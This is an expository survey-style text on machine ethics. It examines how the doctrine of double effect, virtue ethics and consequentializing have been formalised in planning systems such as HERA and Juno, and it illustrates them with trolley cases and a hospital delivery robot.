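The HERA software now has versions in Python and Prolog that include Kant's rule against treating people merely as means, according to *Machine Ethics Part II*, teaching materials from the University of Edinburgh. Lindner writes in *Felix Lindner Publications* that the formal version of this rule depends on how actions causally affect persons. It could therefore forbid using someone even if doing so causes no harm.

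Govindarajulu and Bringsjord ran their two cases in a theorem prover, with a value of −1 for each death and a requirement that the net benefit exceed 0.5. They gave the agent an obligation to save the two people, from which the logic derived an intention to do so. Removing the man on the side track makes no difference to the two people's survival, but without the man on the bridge nothing stops the trolley. The prover therefore classed the switch as permissible and the push as impermissible. Each simulation took about a second or less. They also sketched a simpler test for STRIPS planners, in which a harm is a means if it is a precondition of one action and a later action produces the good effect. Lindner and colleagues object that the two actions may serve different parts of the goal. If the hospital robot makes two unrelated deliveries, a harm that it needs for the first would count as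 a means to the second.

Their version of the doctrine adds the condition that, if the act has bad effects, the agent must wish that the situation were different and that it did not have to act. The first paper left this condition informal. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *Counterfactual Conditionals in Quantified Modal Logic*, split it into a desire to be in a situation that offers a permitted action with no bad effects, and a belief that in such a situation the agent would not perform the act in question.

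This could change the verdict on plan D. Plan A, in which the hospital robot waits, is permitted and has no bad effects, so an agent that met the condition would choose it. The condition may not capture reluctance, however. In the trolley tests, the prover derived the desire and the belief from axioms about agents in general, such as that an agent outside a dilemma chooses an action with only good effects. The proofs took about 0.8 seconds for the desire and about 8.4 seconds for the belief.

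The belief is a counterfactual, a statement about what would happen if something were different. To prove "if p were true, q would be true", the program searches its existing statements for a set that is consistent with p and that, together with p, implies q. Any such set is enough, so the program can sometimes prove two counterfactuals with opposite conclusions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call their formula for the desire a first formulation that needs refinement.

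### Harms that would have happened anyway

In HERA's third test case, an overloaded boat is about to sink. If the crew throw the biggest person into the sea, that person dies and the other three passengers survive. If they don't, all four drown. The equations are:

ship sinks := not thrown

biggest person dies := thrown or ship sinks

other three die := ship sinks

If "thrown" is reversed, the ship sinks and the biggest person dies anyway. Throwing is therefore not a but-for cause of the death, and HERA's version of double effect permits it. Some people would accept that verdict, since refusing to act saves nobody, but it rests on the hard-to-believe claim that the crew didn't cause the death of someone they threw into the sea.

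Testing combinations of actions solves part of this problem. Suppose a robot leaves two boxes in a dark corridor, either of which would make a nurse fall. The nurse falls unless the robot skips both actions. Under Lindner and colleagues' test for plans, the robot therefore caused the fall, but under a test that reverses one action at a time, it did not. Lindner and Möllney acknowledge in *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles* that HERA's simple logic can't treat a combination of actions as a cause. Testing combinations doesn't help in the boat case, because the other cause of death is the sinking ship, so the biggest person dies whichever of the crew's actions the planner skips.

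Another repair replaces counterfactuals with the actual effects of the actions. In *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022), a plan causes a fact if the fact holds at the end and some action in the plan had it as an effect. Under this definition, the crew cause the death if the modeller lists it among the effects of throwing.

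The definition also makes do-no-harm easy to build into an ordinary planner. For each harmful fact, the designer adds a marker that starts as false. Any action that produces the harm sets the marker to true, and any action that removes the harm sets it back to false. The designer then extends the goal so that, for each harm, either the harm or its marker must be false at the end. Every plan the planner finds will satisfy the principle, with no need to simulate shortened versions of the plan.

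However, the definition misses harms that arise through timed events. In Lindner and colleagues' model of the switch case, pulling the lever only moves the lever, and the trolley's advance, a timed event, kills the man. No action has his death as an effect, so the pull would satisfy do-no-harm. Krarup and colleagues avoid this by leaving out timed events and making the death a direct effect of the pull. Berreby and colleagues' logic program, which also avoids counterfactuals, would attribute the death to the pull because it traces chains of events through their preconditions. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) summarises Berreby and colleagues' version of double effect as a set of rules against actions that are bad in themselves, that bring about good through a bad effect, or that do more harm than good. But Berreby and colleagues define a consequence so broadly that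 a robot holding a door open for a thief would count as a cause of the theft.

### How finely to describe a harm

The test for means has a different weakness, which Dennis and Fisher discovered by accident and describe in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). They were using Juno, a reimplementation of HERA, to model a smart home in which a fire breaks out at night. The home can switch on the lights and tell people to leave, but the occupants can leave only if the lights are on, because they need to see. People's safety is worth 10, and having the lights on is worth −1 because it uses electricity. Having the lights on is therefore a bad consequence that serves as a means to a good one, so double effect forbids switching them on, and the home would not evacuate anyone.

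The condition on means is a hard constraint, so the size of the numbers is irrelevant here, and a trivial harm blocks a rescue just as a death would. Dennis and Fisher report that the developers of Juno couldn't agree on a solution at first but now lean towards representing the electricity use separately from the lights. "Lights on" would become neutral and lead to a further fact, "electricity used", which is bad but not needed for anyone to escape.

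That seems right for the smart home, but with the same modelling choice, the push in the footbridge case would no longer count as using harm as a means. Lindner and colleagues use one fact, "man dead on track". A modeller could split it into "man on track", which stops the trolley, and "man dead", which doesn't. Deleting only his death would leave the five alive, so his death would become a side effect. Double effect would then forbid the push only because the modeller gave the act a value of −1. The opposite change is possible for Plan D. If the model contained the single bad fact "nurse away from the other patient", and the robot needed the nurse to be away in order to get help, the wait would become a means and double effect would forbid the plan.

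Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test is less sensitive to such splitting, because it removes the man as well as his death, but its result depends on which people and objects the harmful fact mentions. If plan D's harm is written as "patient waiting", the test removes the patient and the delivery still succeeds. If it is written as "patient waiting for nurse", the test also removes the nurse, the delivery fails, and the wait counts as a means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord describe their definition as far from perfect but adequate as a first attempt. None of these tests determines which description of a harm is right, so a designer who uses double effect should check the verdicts on cases where the answer is clear, as Dennis and Fisher did with the fire.

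### Explaining a verdict

A verdict that depends on causes and means is hard to check by eye, so several of these systems can explain their verdicts. For example, IMMANUEL, a robot that runs HERA, can tell a user that the doctrine of double effect forbids a lie because lying would use a bad means.

Lindner and Möllney distinguish sufficient from necessary reasons. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees the verdict, and a necessary reason is something without which the verdict would have been different. Suppose the hospital robot's plan includes both a false alarm and an entry without consent, and the badness of either one is sufficient to make the plan impermissible. The robot has to mention both to help the user repair the plan, because a user who hears only about the alarm might remove it and find the plan still impermissible.

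The extracted reasons can sound odd. In a trolley problem with one person on each track, HERA's justification for doing nothing under do-no-harm is that inaction causes neither the death of the first person nor the survival of the second. Mentioning survival is logically correct because the formula covers every consequence, but few people would think survival needs excusing.

Users may also want to know why the robot didn't do something else. *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2020) describes a care robot that can either lie to a man called Frank or beg him to exercise. When a supervisor suggests begging, the system makes the planner produce a new plan that includes it. The system then explains that the original plan is impermissible because lying is bad, while the new one is permissible because begging is not. The 2022 version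 also handles suggestions that no permissible plan can include. For these, it drops the ethical principle, finds a plan that follows the suggestion, and states what is wrong with that plan.

Krarup and colleagues tested such explanations in an online study, analysing responses from 245 of the 300 participants. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the switch case, with a reason based on deontology, utilitarianism or do-no-harm. Half of the versions also covered the alternative action. Participants then predicted what the same robot would conclude about the footbridge case. Those given the utilitarian reason thought the robot was more likely to approve of pushing the man than did those given either of the other reasons. Mentioning the alternative action made no significant difference.

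Krarup and colleagues conclude that participants understood the robot's principle and did not just report their own views. This conclusion is convincing for the utilitarian reason, which contains the comparison between five lives and one. But the deontological reason was only that pulling a lever is not inherently bad. To predict that the robot would object to pushing, participants had to assume that it shared their view of pushing, so a robot with different act values would have surprised them. The study did not include double effect, and Krarup and colleagues suspect that a principle with several conditions would need an explanation of the principle itself.

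A robot could also admit that its principles conflict, as they do in both trolley cases. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel suggest that it might then hesitate and ask people what they think is right. However, in a pilot study by Hanna Stellmach and Lindner, 80 people watched a video of a robot explaining its decision in a moral dilemma, and those who didn't already know the dilemma seemed to blame the robot more for the same decision when it expressed uncertainty.

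## How can a virtue be turned into a test on plans?

Double effect takes account of what an agent intends, which a planner can find in its goal. Virtue depends on much more than the goal. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) summarises Aristotle as holding that a virtuous person's feelings and actions must be fitting in their timing, object and manner, and that the person must have good reasons for them. Suppose one nurse gladly stays late to help a patient, and another resents it but makes herself stay. They carry out the same plan, so no test on plans can tell them apart, yet Aristotle would call the first virtuous and the second merely self-controlled.

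Even with feelings set aside, virtues are hard to turn into a test. Stenseke (2021), in *Artificial virtuous agents*, points out that words such as "courage" and "fairness" both describe and evaluate conduct, so people need experience and a grasp of context to apply them. Critics conclude that virtue ethics cannot be codified. The philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse nevertheless proposed that the right action is what a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do. To test plans this way, a planner needs a stand-in for the virtuous agent, and researchers have tried several.

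The stand-in also has to cover practical wisdom. *The Virtuous Machine* (Berberich and Diepold, 2018) follows the philosopher Shannon Vallor in dividing practical wisdom into three abilities. Moral attention is noticing that a situation calls for a moral response. Moral concern is knowing how far to extend one's care, and prudential judgement is choosing the fitting act, away from the extremes. In the paper's example, an elderly woman boards a full bus. Noticing that she needs a seat is harder than deciding to offer her one. In a planning model, the designer has already done the noticing. "Another patient kept waiting" counts against the hospital robot's plan D only because the designer thought to include that fact.

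### Minimum levels on values

Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024), in *Virtue ethics in autonomous agents*, replace the virtuous agent with a set of thresholds. A value such as honesty is a standard for assessing situations, and a situation can promote it to a greater or lesser extent. A virtue r sets a minimum, min(v, r), for each value v that is relevant to it. For plans, the definition becomes:

π satisfies r if and only if v(π) ≥ min(v, r) for every value v relevant to r.

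A plan is moral if it satisfies every virtue. If two virtues set different minimums for the same value, the plan has to reach the higher one. A plan's scores depend on the action and its circumstances as well as the consequences, so a lie can lower a plan's score even if it does no damage. The test doesn't compare values such as honesty and care, so they need no common unit. The agent compares values only when it chooses among the plans that pass.

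Suppose the hospital wants its robot to have a virtue of good nursing, with thresholds of 6 for honesty, 5 for care and 5 for respect. The scores below are invented and run from 0 to 10.

| Plan | Honesty (at least 6) | Care (at least 5) | Respect (at least 5) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: waits | 10 | 3 | 10 | Fails on care |
| B: crosses a room without consent | 8 | 8 | 2 | Fails on respect |
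| C: raises a false alarm | 0 | 9 | 5 | Fails on honesty |
| D: asks a nurse for help | 10 | 7 | 9 | Passes |
| E: stays put | 10 | 0 | 10 | Fails on care |

Only plan D remains. Plan C has the highest score for care, but that can't make up for the lie. Plan A, which double effect also permitted, fails here because leaving a patient without medicine for 20 minutes shows too little care. The verdicts depend on the thresholds. With a threshold of 3 for care, plan A would pass, and with a threshold of 8, no plan would.

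This encoding keeps the idea that there are several kinds of moral reason and that an agent should not trade one for another, but it leaves out any deliberation about what the virtues are. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek declare the virtues in advance because they think machines should follow human ethics and not work out their own. They treat practical wisdom as the whole mechanism the agent uses to infer which decisions satisfy the virtues. They also equate satisfying the virtues with bringing about *eudaimonia*, or human flourishing, which is a strong conclusion to draw from a few scores.

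A minimum score also captures only half of Aristotle's idea that a virtue lies between two vices. It can exclude a cowardly plan but not a reckless one, because no score for courage is too high. The designer would have to add an upper limit or a second value such as caution.

### A ranking of needs

Bench-Capon represents a virtue as a way of ranking values or needs. His definitions use Maslow's hierarchy, in which level 1 contains the most basic needs, such as food, and level 5 contains self-fulfilment:

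- An agent is selfish if it puts its own needs above another's more basic needs.
- It is altruistic if it puts another's more basic needs above its own.
- It is sacrificial if it puts another's needs above its own more basic needs.

An ethical agent must be altruistic and must not be selfish. It may be sacrificial but doesn't have to be. The designer therefore checks the agent's ranking instead of each plan. This brings the test closer to an assessment of character, because an agent with a selfish ranking has a vice even when nobody else needs anything.

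In the ant and grasshopper scenario, solitary play meets a level 5 need, the communal feast a level 3 need and food a level 1 need. An agent that plays all summer without thinking of winter is irresponsible. If it thinks of winter but risks starving anyway, it is imprudent. If it expects a worker to give up the feast to feed it, it is selfish. Bench-Capon concludes that virtue ethics clearly favours work. But if the agents have agreed to take turns being idle, playing shows none of these vices.

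In winter, a worker who gives its surplus food to a starving player is altruistic. Whether it may refuse depends on what happened earlier. If the player was idle by agreement, refusing is selfish and breaks a promise. If the player was lazy, refusing shows justice, and refusing only after a second offence shows tolerance. Bench-Capon is wary of mercy because other players may exploit it. A planner could reproduce these judgments only if its states recorded why the player has no food.

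To choose an action, the agent builds arguments for and against each option. Each argument is based on a value, and an objection fails if its value ranks below that of the argument it attacks. The agent can also use arguments from outside its own model. For example, a grasshopper with a gun can tell the ant that she will shoot it if it refuses her food, and the ant can add this argument to its own. If the ant wrongly thinks she is bluffing, it makes a misjudgement, not a moral error. Being able to take advice is an advantage over the ant that trusts an incomplete model, but it comes from the method of argumentation, so a consequentialist agent could do it too.

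The encoding also helps explain an agent's choices in terms people recognise. Bench-Capon imagines a chess program that accepts a draw when its team needs a win. Others can give the program an argument based on the team's needs, and if it still takes the draw, its ranking of values shows that it put its own record first. People can recognise that as selfishness, whereas "I maximised my expected utility" tells them little.

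Zurek and Stachura-Zurek object that a ranking lets an agent promote one value while harming another too much. Suppose the robot compares plans on its top value and uses the others only to break ties. The scores in the table then illustrate the danger, because a robot that ranks care first raises the false alarm. One that ranks honesty first and care second asks the nurse, and one that ranks respect first and care second waits. Bench-Capon's definitions don't settle which ranking to choose, because they compare the agent's own needs with other people's, and a robot has no needs. He suggests that the robot adopt human needs. If it adopts those of the patient waiting for medicine, it may well cross the other patient's room, since medicine is a more basic need than privacy.

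### Are thresholds only rules?

A sceptic could say that "respect must be at least 5" is just a prohibition on disrespectful plans with a numerical threshold. The planner enforces it as a hard constraint, as it would a ban on lying. The mathematics is not specific to virtue ethics either. Wyner, Zurek and colleagues used thresholds on values to encode consequentialist norms, and Zurek and Stachura-Zurek concede that their own model is partly consequentialist because it counts the results of actions.

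They reply that their thresholds govern the motives behind a decision instead of marking particular acts as obligatory or forbidden. In their view, an agent acts to promote values, so a virtue works like an abstract goal that expresses an ideal moral attitude, and nobody has to list the forbidden acts. If the robot clears the corridor by playing a recording of a senior doctor's voice, the honesty threshold applies even though no rule mentions recordings. But a general rule against deception would also apply once someone had classified the recording as deceptive, which weakens the reply.

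Hursthouse's work suggests a different reply, which accepts that virtues yield rules. Stenseke reports her examples, such as "do what is courageous" and "do not do what is unjust". On this view, following such a rule takes judgement, because people have to know what courage, for example, requires in a given situation.

That seems the better reply, and it moves the question from the thresholds to the scores. If a program gives plan C a 0 for honesty because the plan contains an act on a list of lies, the threshold is a deontological norm. If the program computes the score from the final state, the norm is consequentialist. The encoding is arguably virtue-based only if the scores reflect something like the judgement of an experienced and decent nurse. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek say the main difficulty is evaluating the available decisions, and they leave open whether anyone can build a program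 that does this. They allow machine learning for this component but reject it for the ethical decision, because people can't inspect its reasons. But if a learned component supplies the scores, most of the ethical judgement happens in that component.

### Learning from admired people

One possible source of judgement is other people. In the philosopher Linda Zagzebski's theory, people understand "honest" much as they understand "water". They can use the word without a definition because they can point to examples. They pick out moral examples, or exemplars, by the emotion of admiration, and then study what those people are like. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, turn this into logic, starting with the utility of an event e at time t:

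ν(e, t) = Σ (value of the facts that e brings about − value of the facts that e ends),

with the sum taken over every moment after t up to a chosen horizon. The other definitions build on this one:

1. Agent a admires agent b's action if a is pleased, a and b are different, and a believes that b performed the action earlier and that its utility is above zero.
2. An exemplar for a learner is someone who has triggered the learner's admiration at least n times.
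3. A trait is a pair ⟨σ, α⟩ of a kind of situation and a kind of action. Someone has the trait if they performed actions of kind α in at least m situations that σ generalises.
4. A learner who believes that an exemplar has a trait adopts it, and from then on does α whenever σ holds.
5. A virtuous agent is an exemplar for at least n agents, and a virtue is a trait that at least n virtuous agents have.

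The learner generalises by replacing whatever differs between examples with a variable. For example, it generalises "honest when talking with Jack" and "honest when talking with Jill" to "honest when talking with anyone". This method needs only a few examples, so it suits moral learning better than methods that need thousands.

In a simulation, a seller truthfully describes one new item and one old one. An agent watching the seller learns a form of honesty, and when someone asks it about a third item, it answers truthfully. The theorem prover took 3.6 seconds. The programmers told the agent that the seller was an exemplar, so the simulation did not test the theory's most distinctive step, identifying an exemplar. The learned trait is also narrower than honesty, because the agent states what it believes only when doing so has positive utility.

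Admiration here depends on outcomes, and Stenseke objects that this makes the model fundamentally consequentialist. The hospital example supports his objection. If each plan is treated as a single action whose effects are the facts in its final state, valued as in the utilitarian test, an observer could admire a nurse who raised a false alarm, because the values total 10. The researchers' earlier paper, *One Formalization of Virtue Ethics via Learning* (2018), also required that the admired action have no bad effects. This requirement makes the problem worse, because the false alarm still qualifies but the truthful request doesn't, since another patient has to wait.

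The definition of learning also has a gap, because the learner adopts any trait it believes an exemplar has, whether or not that trait earned the admiration. A robot that admires a nurse for her honesty could also pick up her habit of leaving trolleys in doorways. The definition of a trait ignores exceptions, so someone who tells the truth on m occasions and lies on m others has both traits. The earlier paper's definition was stricter and required the action in a large fraction of the situations where alternatives were available. Finally, the formula for a virtue omits the word "virtuous", which appears in the accompanying text, so read literally it makes any common habit a virtue.

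Govindarajulu and colleagues preserve an important idea from virtue ethics, that people learn goodness from good people before they can define it. But once a robot has learned a trait, the trait is an ordinary rule of the form "if σ, then α". If the robot learned from nurses who always ask for help when a corridor is blocked, the rule allows only plan D, and the robot cannot recognise when waiting would be wiser.

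Berberich and Diepold propose that machines imitate exemplars through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour, estimates the rewards that would best explain it, and trains an agent to pursue the same rewards. Recorded behaviour can also set limits on an agent's policy directly. Berberich and Diepold consider using Plutarch's biographies and the lives of saints as data but expect them to be too few and too remote from modern life, so they suggest collecting examples from the public. Someone still has to decide whose behaviour counts as exemplary, and they propose that each culture choose democratically, which would at least make the choice visible.

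### Dispositions trained by experience

An agent can also learn from the results of its own actions. *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons* (Stenseke, 2022) simulates a world in which 100 agents live on a central island and cross bridges to find food on one of four other islands. Each crossing carries a 10% chance of falling into the water. When an agent asks where the food is, others can tell the truth or lie. When one falls in and calls for help, they can attempt a rescue or ignore the call, and when one begs for food, they can share or refuse.

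Each agent has three virtues, honesty, courage and generosity, with values from −1 (deficiency) to +1 (excess). An agent tells the truth if its honesty is above 0 and shares food if its generosity is above 0. It attempts a rescue if its courage exceeds the strength of the current, which is a random number between −1 and +1. The rescue succeeds if a second random number exceeds that strength; otherwise, both agents drown.

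An agent with a courage of 0, the midpoint of the scale, attempts only rescues that are more likely than not to succeed. If nobody else can help, these are also the rescues that save lives on average, since a successful rescue saves two agents and refusing saves one. In that case, Aristotle's mean coincides with the utilitarian optimum. Honesty and generosity have no meaningful midpoint in practice, because the agent either tells the truth or lies, and a value of 0.1 has the same effect on its answer as a value of 1.

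After each response, the agent checks whether it has moved closer to its own version of *eudaimonia* and strengthens or weakens the virtue accordingly. Selfish agents value their own food and safety. Others value praise and dislike blame, and another type combines selfish and selfless aims. In some runs, agents can also copy the virtues of an exemplar, a more successful agent with the same aim. The table gives the mean death rates over ten runs of 1,000 cycles each.

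| Aim | Without exemplars | With exemplars |
|---|---|---|
| None (no learning) | 2.45 | Not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| Selfish and selfless combined | 1.84 | 1.80 |

Seeking praise did little better than not learning at all, because the other agents praised reckless rescues and excessive giving. Copying exemplars made the selfish agents much worse, presumably because the most successful exemplars were the most selfish. The same learning method can therefore train virtue or vice, depending on the aim the designer supplies.

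Stenseke anticipates the objection that this is really consequentialism. He answers that outcomes guide the learning but the agent's character produces the actions. A second objection is that "if courage is high enough, attempt the rescue" is a rule. He replies that dispositions are meant for situations where such rules don't apply. A large neural network may behave in ways that no simple rule describes, even though each of its units follows one. But these agents have three adjustable numbers and a handful of conditional rules, so the second objection seems fair for this experiment. Stenseke also judges the agents by how many die, and admits that this is a utilitarian measure. Because each kind of request involves only one virtue, the agents never face a conflict between honesty and kindness.

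Development is the aspect of virtue that the experiment preserves best. Virtues change with practice, and practical wisdom is the learning itself. *Bounded Morality* (2026) captures this idea by defining virtue as a learned policy that assigns an action to each situation without look-ahead. All the computation happens during training, which makes the agent fast when time is short but sensitive to context. Used as a test, such a policy would accept a plan only if the trained agent would choose every step. The designer could run the test but could not easily say in advance which plans it excludes. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek reject learned ethics partly for this reason, and partly because a system can learn to give good answers on bad grounds.

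*Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats virtues as stable habits of a policy and proposes testing whether they last when incentives, partners or contexts change. This suits dispositions better than judging a single plan. A hospital could test whether its robot still refuses to raise a false alarm when prompt delivery earns a larger reward, or when no nurse is nearby. The proposal is a research agenda and does not include a working agent. It also recommends keeping the trade-offs between virtues explicit instead of merging them into one reward, and learning from ethical traditions other than virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) similarly describes virtues as starting assumptions that steer a policy toward stable, beneficial traits while it learns.

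Other recent work trains language models on written descriptions of a virtuous agent. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) draws its description from the *Nicomachean Ethics*. One article of that description instructs the assistant to evaluate every instruction rather than treat it as a command. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) also tests a minimal description, which offers only directions such as "Do what a virtuous person would do" and no account of virtuous conduct. During training, the model criticises and revises its answers using whatever concept of virtue it already has. This method comes closer to Hursthouse's criterion than any of the formal encodings do, because it doesn't replace the thick words with formal definitions. A hospital could ask such a model to score the robot's plans for honesty and care, but it would then have to trust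 a concept of virtue that nobody has written down.

### A character with adjustable settings

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) combines fixed rules with experienced judgement and uses character to decide between them. In its simulation, a care robot reminds an elderly resident to take a medicine. The resident postpones the reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that the medicine is still there. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose and move on, or remind the resident again. One of its rules forbids disobeying the resident, and another requires a report when someone acknowledges a reminder without taking the medicine.

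The robot also has a store of cases in which a practitioner with more than ten years' experience in elder care judged what to do. It looks up the three most similar cases to find out whether the practitioner would approve of an action and which value the approval was meant to serve. If the rules and the cases agree, the robot follows them. If they disagree, it decides using its character settings for the resident's autonomy, the resident's wellbeing and its own willingness to take risks.

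This test also uses thresholds, but they determine when the robot may break its rules. If the robot's setting for a value is C, on a scale from 0 to 10, an action that breaks a rule to serve that value must score at least (10 − C)/10 on it. If the action serves a different value, its score on this one may fall as low as (C − 10)/10. With a wellbeing setting of 8, for example, a robot may break a rule to serve wellbeing if the action scores at least 0.2 on wellbeing. With a setting of 2, the action must score at least 0.8. If the robot breaks the rule to serve another value, the wellbeing score may fall to −0.2 with a setting of 8 and to −0.8 with a setting of 2. The risk must also stay within the robot's limit.

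Ramanayake and Nallur ran four characters through six cases, which differed in the importance of the medicine and the number of doses already missed. When a missed dose was dangerous, as with insulin, all four alerted the care worker at once, because the stored cases agreed with the rule. They differed over a painkiller with no earlier missed doses:

- A robot that favoured autonomy and accepted risk reminded the resident twice more and then recorded the missed dose, as did a robot with moderate settings.
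- A robot that favoured autonomy but avoided risk kept on reminding the resident.
- A robot that favoured wellbeing reminded the resident again and then alerted the care worker.

Two ethicists rated the behaviour from 1 to 5, and only one of their 48 ratings was below 3. The exception was a 2 for the moderate robot, which kept pestering a resident who had already missed two doses of a minor medicine.

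This design preserves more of practical wisdom than fixed thresholds do. It draws on experience of particular cases, lets the robot break a rule for a good reason, and logs the cases behind each decision. For the hospital robot, it could permit plan B when a patient urgently needs the medicine and forbid it otherwise. But all the experience comes from one practitioner, and the settings are coarse. Ramanayake and Nallur acknowledge that if a care home wanted the robot to respect autonomy when a medicine matters and protect wellbeing when it matters less, no combination of settings would achieve that.

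A deeper difficulty is that the design doesn't distinguish good characters from bad ones. A care home picks the robot's character according to its preferences, whereas for Aristotle some characters are vicious however consistently people act on them. The ratings have the same problem, because the ethicists took the robot's assigned character into account. In one case, a resident had missed two doses of a moderately important medicine, and the two robots that most favoured autonomy alerted a care worker. One ethicist gave them only a 3, explaining that robots with such extreme characters should have overridden the expert.

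## Can one type of norm be rewritten as another?

Some of the encodings described so far are hard to tell apart. A threshold for a virtue can work like a prohibition, and Wyner and colleagues' consequentialist filter excludes particular acts. Several philosophers claim that we can "consequentialize" any plausible moral theory, that is, restate it as a form of consequentialism by choosing a suitable ranking of outcomes. This would explain the similarities.

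### Building the rule into the outcome

James Dreier described the method in 1993. It counts the features of an act that a theory treats as morally relevant among the act's consequences. If the theory forbids breaking promises, the new version treats a broken promise as a bad consequence. In this debate, an act's outcome is everything that would be true if the agent performed the act, including the act itself. The final states in the hospital example are narrower because they leave out the lie in plan C.

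The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical procedure for doing this, which ranks the outcome of every permitted act above the outcome of every forbidden alternative. To restate the test on act values, a designer could give the hospital robot's plans A, D and E a score of 1 and plans B and C a score of 0. Maximising the score then permits A, D and E, as the original test does. But the designer has to apply the original test first to find the scores, so the restatement has no benefit for planning.

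In *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), Douglas Portmore argues that every plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. He hopes to keep what is attractive about consequentialism without its unwelcome conclusions. Seth Lazar has the more practical aim of applying decision theory to deontological duties. Robot designers have a similar practical reason, because many planners and learning programs are built to maximise a score. They need a score that has few weights and gives the right verdicts in new situations.

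### Brown's three conditions

Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, argues that some theories resist this treatment. In his model, an agent i chooses from a finite set X of possible worlds, one for each available act. A moral theory permits some of them, and Rᵢ(X) is the set of those it permits. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one complete ranking of worlds for which Rᵢ(X) always consists of the highest-ranked members of X. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense if and only if it meets three conditions:

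1. Agent neutrality: Rᵢ(X) = Rⱼ(X) for all agents i and j.
2. No moral dilemmas: Rᵢ(X) is never empty.
3. Dominance: if x and y belong to both X and Y, and Rᵢ(X) contains x but not y, then Rᵢ(Y) does not contain y.

Dominance means that if y is wrong in one situation where x is right, y must be wrong wherever x is available. Brown gives examples of theories that fail each condition.

| Theory | Condition it fails | Reason |
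|---|---|---|
| Never violate a right yourself | Agent neutrality | Two agents with the same options may have to choose differently, each to avoid its own violation. |
| Special duties to family and friends | Agent neutrality | Different agents have different people to favour. |
| Absolute prohibitions that can clash | No moral dilemmas | An agent may be unable to avoid breaking one of them. |
| Satisficing utilitarianism: reach at least 80% of the best available total | Dominance | The standard rises when a better option becomes available. |
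| Self-other utilitarianism: do what is best for everyone, or best for everyone except yourself | Dominance | An option that meets neither standard may meet one if the best option disappears. |
| Paretian utilitarianism: avoid an option only if another is better for someone and worse for nobody | Dominance | A forbidden option becomes permissible if the better one disappears. |

The hospital robot's plans B, C and D are worth 9, 10 and 8, so all three reach at least 80% of the best total. If a plan worth 11 became available, the standard would rise from 8 to 8.8, and D would fail while B still passed. Because B is available in both situations, dominance requires D to be wrong in both.

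A fixed threshold of 8 satisfies dominance but can produce dilemmas: if only plans A and E were available, neither would reach it. Any test that each plan passes or fails on its own, such as a ban on lying or a minimum score for honesty, can also leave the admissible set empty, whereas a ranking of finitely many plans always has at least one plan at the top.

Dreier replies that a theory with such dilemmas is implausible, so nobody needs to restate it. Martin Peterson suggests a circular ranking in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so every option is worse than another. Brown's definition excludes circular rankings, and a planner that gives each plan a single number can't represent one either. *Consequentializing moral dilemmas* describes five ways to restate theories with dilemmas, but finds that each either creates dilemmas in unintuitive cases or depends on unsupported assumptions.

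### Goals and side constraints

The condition of agent neutrality relates to a distinction Robert Nozick drew in 1974. Someone who treats respect for rights as a goal tries to minimise the total number of violations. Someone who treats it as a side constraint refuses to violate a right even if refusing leads to more violations by others.

Suppose a second delivery robot has a fault and will raise two false alarms unless the first robot raises one. If avoiding false alarms is a goal, the first robot should raise a false alarm, since one is fewer than two, but if it is a side constraint, the robot may not. Giving "false alarm raised" a negative fact value for each alarm encodes the goal but not the constraint. Making the value more negative doesn't help, because two alarms are still twice as bad as one, and the larger difference between them strengthens the case for the first robot to raise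 its false alarm.

The usual repair is to let each agent rank outcomes differently, with its own violations counting most. Brown objects that this leaves no single good that everyone ought to maximise. Nathan Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that even a theory with the same values for everyone can be consistent with such constraints. A designer probably doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the score only has to guide one robot and can count the forbidden acts in that robot's own plan.

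### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose the designer subtracts a penalty λ for each lie and each entry without consent. If k(π) is the number of these acts in plan π, which ends in state sₙ, then

score(π) = u(sₙ) − λ · k(π).

Here k is 1 for plans B and C and 0 for the others.

| Penalty and stakes | A | B | C | D | E | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 0 | C |
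| Penalty of 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 0 | C and D |
| Penalty of 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0 | D |
| Penalty of 3, fact values multiplied by ten | 40 | 87 | 97 | 80 | 0 | C |
| Penalty of 21, fact values multiplied by ten | 40 | 69 | 79 | 80 | 0 | D |

Any penalty above 2 makes plan D the best, as does maximising under a strict ban on both acts. If the stakes are ten times higher, plan C leads plan D by 20, so the penalty has to exceed 20. For stakes m times higher, it has to exceed 2m. High enough stakes will therefore justify the lie under any finite penalty the designer fixes in advance, whereas an absolute rule would never allow it. People who think a false alarm is justified when a life depends on it may see this as an advantage.

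The penalty has to stay the same while the stakes rise. Multiplying every number by ten, including the penalty, would leave the ranking unchanged. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) explains that two utility functions can mean the same thing if they express the same preferences.

A finite penalty can work if the designer can limit the total fact value of a plan. If each plan's fact values add up to between 0 and 10, a penalty of 11 gives every plan with a forbidden act a score below 0. Requiring a score of at least 0 then leaves plans A, D and E, the same plans that the test on act values admits.

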